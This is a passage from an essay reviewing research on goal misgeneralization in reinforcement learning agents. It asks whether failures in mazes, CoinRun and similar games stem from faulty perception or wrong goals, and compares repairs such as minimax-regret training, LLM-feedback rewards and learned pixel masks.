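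Ngo and colleagues leave open how far this picture applies to a single-network agent. They say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes the policy favours. A single network could do this implicitly, and they cite evidence that some of the necessary abilities can emerge. In a simple car-racing game, for example, models learned to predict the results of actions as a by-product of learning to get reward.

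*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026) describes a more detailed case in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. In certain channels, a high activation on a square means that the agent will push a box from that square in a particular direction. The filters that connect these channels encode how each action changes a box's position, so they form part of a learned transition model. The filters extend plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and when a plan runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps. A network can therefore store knowledge of the dynamics in an identifiable place even if nobody built a separate module for it. It is harder to say whether the channels themselves contain beliefs or intentions, since an active square represents both a location and a planned push.

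Even an agent with separate modules can have a fault that fits two labels. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* studies agents in which a generator proposes targets and an evaluator estimates whether the agent can reach them. Such an agent should rank a target by

reward on the way + discount × value after arrival

where the discount shrinks as the journey gets longer and is 0 if the agent can never arrive.

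In one test game, the agent must find a sword and a shield before it fights a monster. It cannot drop either item, so once it has the sword, it cannot reach any state in which it lacks the sword. For one agent, about 3 percent of the generated targets were states that don't exist in the game, and about 5 percent were real states that the agent could not reach from where it was. Suppose an impossible target would be worth 1 on arrival and an achievable one 0.7, with no reward on the way. If the evaluator wrongly gives both a discount of 0.9, they score 0.9 and 0.63, and the agent heads for the impossible one. If the evaluator gives the impossible target a discount of 0, the agent chooses the achievable one.

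According to the thesis, this kind of error contributes to failures of both capability and goal selection. The proposed repair trains the evaluator on impossible targets as well as ones the agent has experienced, which should reduce both kinds of failure. The argument is convincing as an account of how these agents work, but the experiments did not count goal and capability failures separately. They measured errors in the evaluator's estimates, how often the agents chose impossible targets, and how well the agents did in unfamiliar tasks. In this case, we can identify the faulty component exactly but still can't give the failure a single label.

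### Is the division real?

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization is "a natural category" because it has distinct causes and poses distinct problems. They are right about the problems, since competently pursuing the wrong thing is the more dangerous failure.

The argument from causes is weaker. It relies on two proposed requirements for goal misgeneralization: training varied enough to produce robust capabilities, and a proxy that correlates with reward in training but not afterwards. These conditions help distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failures, but not from misperception. An agent that relies on the green channel to find a yellow line meets both conditions, yet its failure to notice a red line is perceptual.

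They also compare goal misgeneralization to adversarial robustness failures, in which a small, deliberate change to an input makes a model go wrong. Yet in their introduction they use adversarial examples to show how hard it is to separate capabilities from goals in supervised learning. They think reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty because it separates dynamics from reward. The environment has separate functions for dynamics and reward, but the agent's network may not have a separate part for each.

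A more modest position is that the division is only a useful description of behaviour. The thesis on planning comes close to this when it calls the split between goals and capabilities a sensible behavioural abstraction. Brown and Young provide good evidence that such descriptions are useful. Their model predicts the agents' choices about as well with eight latent weights per agent as with ten. They note that a large enough set of latent variables could trivially capture an agent's behaviour, since one could use every weight in the network. Eight is far too few for that, so the agents' choices must have a fairly simple structure. The modest position therefore understates what the model shows about choice, though it is fair for perception and value, which the model cannot separate.

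The evidence best fits a third position, that perceiving and valuing are separate in some agents but not in others. PlaNet has separate parts for the two, and one can fail without the other. In the Heist network, the same activations seem to represent both where an object is and whether to go there. But even when an agent has separate parts, a failure can fit both labels, as happens in the agents with a target evaluator. Training may matter as much as architecture, because if an object is always worth pursuing, training does little to make a network represent the object separately from its value.

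The answer may even differ between two agents with the same architecture and training procedure. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the random seed could change an agent's preference. If one agent responds to both the red line and the yellow gem, it makes sense to ask how much weight it gives each. If another responds only to the green channel, it doesn't use the red line in its computation, so it can't be undervaluing the line.

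## Do the labels predict which repair will work?

A failure label is useful in practice if an engineer can use it to decide what to change. If an agent misreads the scene, a clearer image or a better internal representation should help. If it pursues the wrong goal, training has to break the correlation between the intended goal and its proxy, for example by sometimes moving the coin away from the end wall.

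For the borderline patterns, the prediction depends on which explanation of the pattern is right.

| Pattern and explanation | Clearer view of the target | Training that separates target from proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the cheese because later layers give it too little weight | Little effect | Should work |
| Passes the cheese because its signal is too weak | Should work | Should work |
| Goes to the yellow gem because it values yellow | Little effect | Should work |
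| Goes to the yellow gem because it cannot detect the red line | Should work | Depends on the training mazes |
| Wanders because its goal is faint | May help | May help |
| Wanders because it has no memory | Little effect | Little effect |

To explain the fourth row, suppose an agent relies on the green channel, and an engineer retrains it in mazes that contain a yellow line and an unrewarded yellow gem. The agent should learn not to approach gems, but nothing in the retraining would teach it to use the red channel. In a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, it might now approach neither and wander instead. To fix the original failure, the training mazes would have to include lines of other colours.

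### Breaking the link between goal and proxy

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed only in what share of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. When that share was just 2 percent, the agents ran past the coin far less often in the test, and larger shares reduced the failure further. Two percent is about 2,000 levels if they used their standard 100,000.

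The maze experiments varied the size of the region in the upper right corner where the cheese could appear. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Coverage may explain the difference from CoinRun. A randomly placed coin can appear anywhere in a level, so even a few such levels sample the whole range of positions, but a mouse trained with a 5 by 5 region never encounters cheese outside it, however long it trains.

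Both experiments show prevention rather than repair, because the agents trained on the altered levels from the start. Repairing a finished agent may be harder. Brown and Young found that values learned in a first stage of training persist through a second, so a retrained agent might learn to fetch the coin and still be drawn to the wall.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains why a few corrective levels may not be enough. It calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly at the true goal. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and training ends with a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the proxy everywhere. For example, if the cheese is outside the corner in only 1 percent of levels, a mouse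 that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 of return on average.

The proposed remedy is to train against an adversary that picks the levels. Regret is the best return possible on a level minus the return the policy gets there, and the aim is to make the policy's worst regret as small as possible:

minimise over policies π: the maximum over level mixtures Λ of [best return on Λ − return of π on Λ]

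If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can make the regret large by selecting only levels where the cheese is away from the corner. The paper proves that a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. The guarantee assumes that the adversary can find the right levels and that the reward is correct in them.

The experiments used three grid games: a maze with cheese usually in the corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. Agents given standard training on a fixed mixture of levels misgeneralized until distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of the mixture in the first and third games, and about 1 percent in the second. In the first game, every regret-based method was robust at 1 percent. The strongest method stored high-regret levels, made edited copies of them,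 and calculated the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001 percent.

Longer standard training was a poor substitute for the regret-based methods. When 0.1 percent of the levels in the dish game were distinguishing levels, agents given standard training gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of standard training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

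These agents received a grid with a separate layer for the cheese's position, so the input always showed the cheese clearly, and a clearer picture could not have repaired them. This is the best evidence that some failures need a goal-side repair, though it doesn't show that the networks had learned to use the cheese layer when the cheese was away from the corner. The paper's maps of test performance also include "blind spots", cheese positions at which certain trained agents fail.

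The regret-based repair may depend on perception. Exact regret is rarely available, so a practical method compares the best return the agent has ever achieved on a level with its recent average. In Keys and Chests, agents seldom achieved a high return on distinguishing levels by luck, and the level-editing method using this estimate did worse than standard training. The estimate could also fail for an agent that cannot detect its target. The agent would rarely reach the target, so its estimated regret would stay near zero and the adversary would drop the levels the agent needs. If so, a perceptual diagnosis would predict that the repair works with exact regret and fails with estimated regret, but nobody seems to have tested this.

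### Changing the reward but not the mazes

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tried to correct a maze agent during training. They paused training after two thirds of its 75 million steps and gave GPT-4 a description of the task and samples of the agent's behaviour. In 80 percent of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the agent could not distinguish the cheese from its usual location.

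Nait El Barj and Sautory then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and recorded 158 attempts. They had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of these attempts, judging each pair in both orders because it tended to favour the attempt shown second. They trained a reward model on GPT-4's preferences and used that model as the reward for the rest of the agent's training, in the original mazes.

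When the cheese region had a size of 2 to 7 or 9, the corrected agent got more reward in the test than an agent that kept the original reward. The gain was largest at size 4, and there was none at size 1, where going to the cheese and going to the corner are the same thing. GPT-4 judged correctly in 77 percent of cases whether a path reached the cheese, although it solved only 10 percent of mazes itself.

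This looks like a goal-side repair, since only the reward changed and the agent never trained on cheese in new places. But penalising the agent for going to the corner without the cheese could also train the network to detect the cheese better inside the region. Nait El Barj and Sautory suggest that agents may learn a position because the cheese is not salient to them, which is a perceptual explanation.

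### Clearer pictures and learned masks

The state itself is the clearest input an agent can get. *DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) is a large dataset of recordings of simulated robots that walk, run or cross a maze to a green sphere. Each step includes an image and the underlying state, such as the robot's position. The images vary in background, camera angle and colours. Policies trained on images did much worse than policies trained on states, so perception does limit these agents.

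However, better representations were hard to obtain. Ortiz and colleagues first trained the visual part of the network on tasks such as inferring the robot's action from two successive images, then trained a policy on its output. This worked no better than training the whole network at once to imitate the recorded actions. It helped when expert recordings were scarce and the researchers could train the visual part on a larger set of recordings of mixed quality.

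Another approach is to hide whatever the agent doesn't need. *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network, the Masker, in front of the actor and critic. The Masker multiplies each pixel by a number between 0 and 1, so a value near 0 turns the pixel almost black. It has three convolutional layers and adds only about 0.2 percent to the number of weights. It learns from the critic's errors alone, so nobody has to label which pixels matter. If it hides something the critic needs, the critic's estimates get worse, and training makes the Masker reveal it again.

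That explains why useful pixels stay visible but not why useless ones disappear. Grooten and colleagues attribute the disappearance to also training on altered copies of each image. An irrelevant pixel changes across these copies while the correct value estimate stays the same, and masking the pixel removes that variation. Their agents matched or beat earlier methods on two sets of simulated tasks with visual distractions, and the method also improved a real robot arm's performance when videos played in the background.

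*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a compact internal state to predict the reward and the next internal state, without requiring it to reconstruct the image. The method got the highest average return on the Distracting Control Suite, a standard set of control tasks with visual distractions. *TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) learns a mask for robots that imitate demonstrations, and reports at least a 30 percent improvement over other methods in unfamiliar settings. In *TaskSense* (2026), a learned attention map settled on a simulated cheetah's legs, but became diffuse when the model no longer had to infer actions from its observations.

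These are real improvements in perception, but the Distracting Control Suite varies only the background, the camera and the robot's colours. It has no second object for the agent to pursue, so a good score is weak evidence of how an agent will respond to yellow gems.

### Why a mask may leave the gem visible

Grooten and colleagues define a pixel as a distraction if changing it would never change the best policy or the value of any action. By that definition, the yellow gem is a distraction for an agent that should reach lines. But the Masker learns from the training mazes, where yellow pixels always mark the reward. Hiding them would make the critic's estimates worse, so the Masker should leave yellow visible. Nothing in training teaches the Masker to hide a yellow gem in a test maze.

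The mask could even make the failure worse. If the altered training images often contain irrelevant red patches, the Masker may learn to darken red, and the red line would then disappear before the actor receives the image. (Some alterations change the colours of the whole image, including the target. Those would work against relying on colour at all.)

The problem also arises in CoinRun, where the end wall marks the coin's place in every training level. Changing the coin's pixels on those levels would not change the best action or its value, so the coin itself meets the definition of a distraction, and a perfectly trained mask could erase it.

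Other ways of defining relevance have the same limit. *DeGuV* (2025), which uses depth to guide its masks, also defines a distraction as something that leaves the optimal value unchanged. Parekh and colleagues aim to keep features that are consistently relevant to the task, but yellowness was relevant in every training maze. Freed and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, their objective produces a representation that merges only situations with the same rewards and equivalent futures. One of these conditions is that the training data cover all histories and actions, which is not true for an agent that has never encountered a coin in the middle of a level.

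A mask can avoid this limit if it is based on information other than reward. *Segment to Focus* (2026) takes masks from image segmentation instead, in a system that learns from video. On the Distracting Control Suite, this system beat every other method that used no action labels on all four tasks with distractors. For the maze, an engineer could use segmentation to hide everything except lines, but would then be telling the agent what the goal is, so the repair would hardly be purely perceptual.

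The alternative is to show the agent that the gem is worthless. The model of Brown and Young gives a rough idea of what this would do. Take an agent that is learning to reach a red cross while an unrewarded red ring is also in the maze, and let P(cross), P(ring) and P(neither) be the chances of each outcome. In the model, each training update pushes the features in these proportions:

- cross shape: 1 − P(cross)
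- red: 1 − P(cross) − P(ring) = P(neither)
- ring shape: −P(ring)

If all three outcomes start equally likely, the cross shape gets twice as large a push as red. Without the ring, the two would get equal pushes. As the agent learns to always reach one of the objects, P(neither) approaches zero and red gains nothing more. The saliency matrix then spreads these pushes to similar features. The model seems to handle distractors well. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained without distractors, its average error on agents trained with them was 0.154, compared with 0.366 for guessing.

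### What the randomly placed coins taught

The 2 percent result is usually described as a repair of the agent's goal. The randomly placed coins may have repaired the goal, taught the network to detect coins in the middle of a level, or done both.

Before the change, three agents might fail to seek mid-level coins for different reasons. The first detects the coins, but they don't affect its actions. The second would steer towards any coin it detected, but it detects coins only beside a wall. The third doesn't detect mid-level coins and wouldn't steer towards them if it did. When any of the three hits a mid-level coin by chance and gets the reward, the algorithm adjusts both the filters and the later weights. After enough such episodes, all three should collect coins, and their test scores could be identical.

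Two percent of training may be enough to build a new detector, so the small share doesn't show that the detector was already there. Over 200 million steps, 2 percent is about 4 million, if the altered levels take about as long as the others. Brown and Young trained maze agents from scratch in 3 million steps per goal, though in a simpler game.

The speed of a repair is more informative than its success, but still ambiguous. Brown and Young's agents often did badly when their goal changed, then recovered quickly. Some had no dip, because the new goal contained a feature they already pursued. A CoinRun agent that began fetching coins after a few hundred altered levels would probably have already had a usable coin detector. Slow learning would be weaker evidence that it lacked one, since an old attraction to the right-hand end could also slow it down.

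The maze regions have the same problem. Enlarging the region weakens the link between cheese and corner, but it also trains the network to detect cheese and steer towards it in more parts of the image, so the experiment cannot separate these effects.

### Varying visibility and the link separately

A crossed experiment would independently vary how visible the target is and how closely it follows the proxy. For example, the cheese could have strong or weak contrast with the floor, and it could be in the corner in every training maze or in only 80 percent of them. This gives four groups of agents. Every agent would then play mazes in which the cheese is away from the corner, with the same contrast as in training.

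| If the failure arises because... | Faint, linked | Clear, linked | Faint, separated | Clear, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the image lacks what the agent needs | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| the network never learned to detect the target away from the proxy | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| the network detects the target but undervalues it or pursues the proxy | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
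| the agent cannot find a route or needs a memory | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If the agent succeeds only in the last group, it had both an image problem and a problem with the link. If either change is enough by itself, the network probably learned to rely on the corner because the cheese was faint and the corner was an easier cue.

The closest existing experiment is in the minimax regret paper. In the dish game, the researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels and the number of input layers showing the dish, which was the proxy. With one layer for the dish and one for the cheese, all the methods were somewhat robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Extra dish layers made standard training much more likely to produce a misgeneralizing agent, while the regret-based methods did about as well as before.

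A simple calculation suggests why. If six layers carry the same signal, each with its own weight, one training step changes all six weights, so a unit's response to the dish changes six times as much as its response to the cheese. Both objects were always fully visible, but how prominently the input showed an object affected which goal the agent learned. However, the experiment varied only the proxy's prominence and did not vary the target's visibility.

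The table's second and third rows are identical because a network that never learned to detect the target needs the same new training levels as one that detects it and pursues something else. The perceptual label therefore predicts the repair when the fault is in the image, as with the lines that vanish when the maze picture is shrunk, but not when the fault is in what the network learned.

Researchers could separate those two rows by taking agents from the clear, linked group and retraining only part of each network on separated levels. If retraining the later layers is enough, the frozen early layers already carried the cheese's position, which counts against a perceptual failure. If the agent improves only when the early layers can change, the failure was probably perceptual. The test needs a control with random early layers, because later layers can sometimes learn to use those too. The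 result also depends on where the researchers divide the network.

Researchers could then erase the cheese from the image at a fork, as suggested earlier for the maze network. A small change in the action probabilities would suggest that the agent undervalues the cheese, while no change would suggest that its goal doesn't include the cheese. Researchers would have to run this test before any retraining.

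For the yellow gem, the visibility factor would be whether the test line appears in one colour channel or all three, and the link factor would be how often training mazes contain an unrewarded yellow gem. For wandering, the experiment needs a third factor, whether the agent has a memory. If adding memory alone gets the mouse to the cheese, neither a perceptual failure nor a wrong goal was the main problem. The experiment is feasible in the simplified mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, where a training run takes about 40 minutes, so four groups of 100 agents would need roughly 270 hours on one graphics processor.
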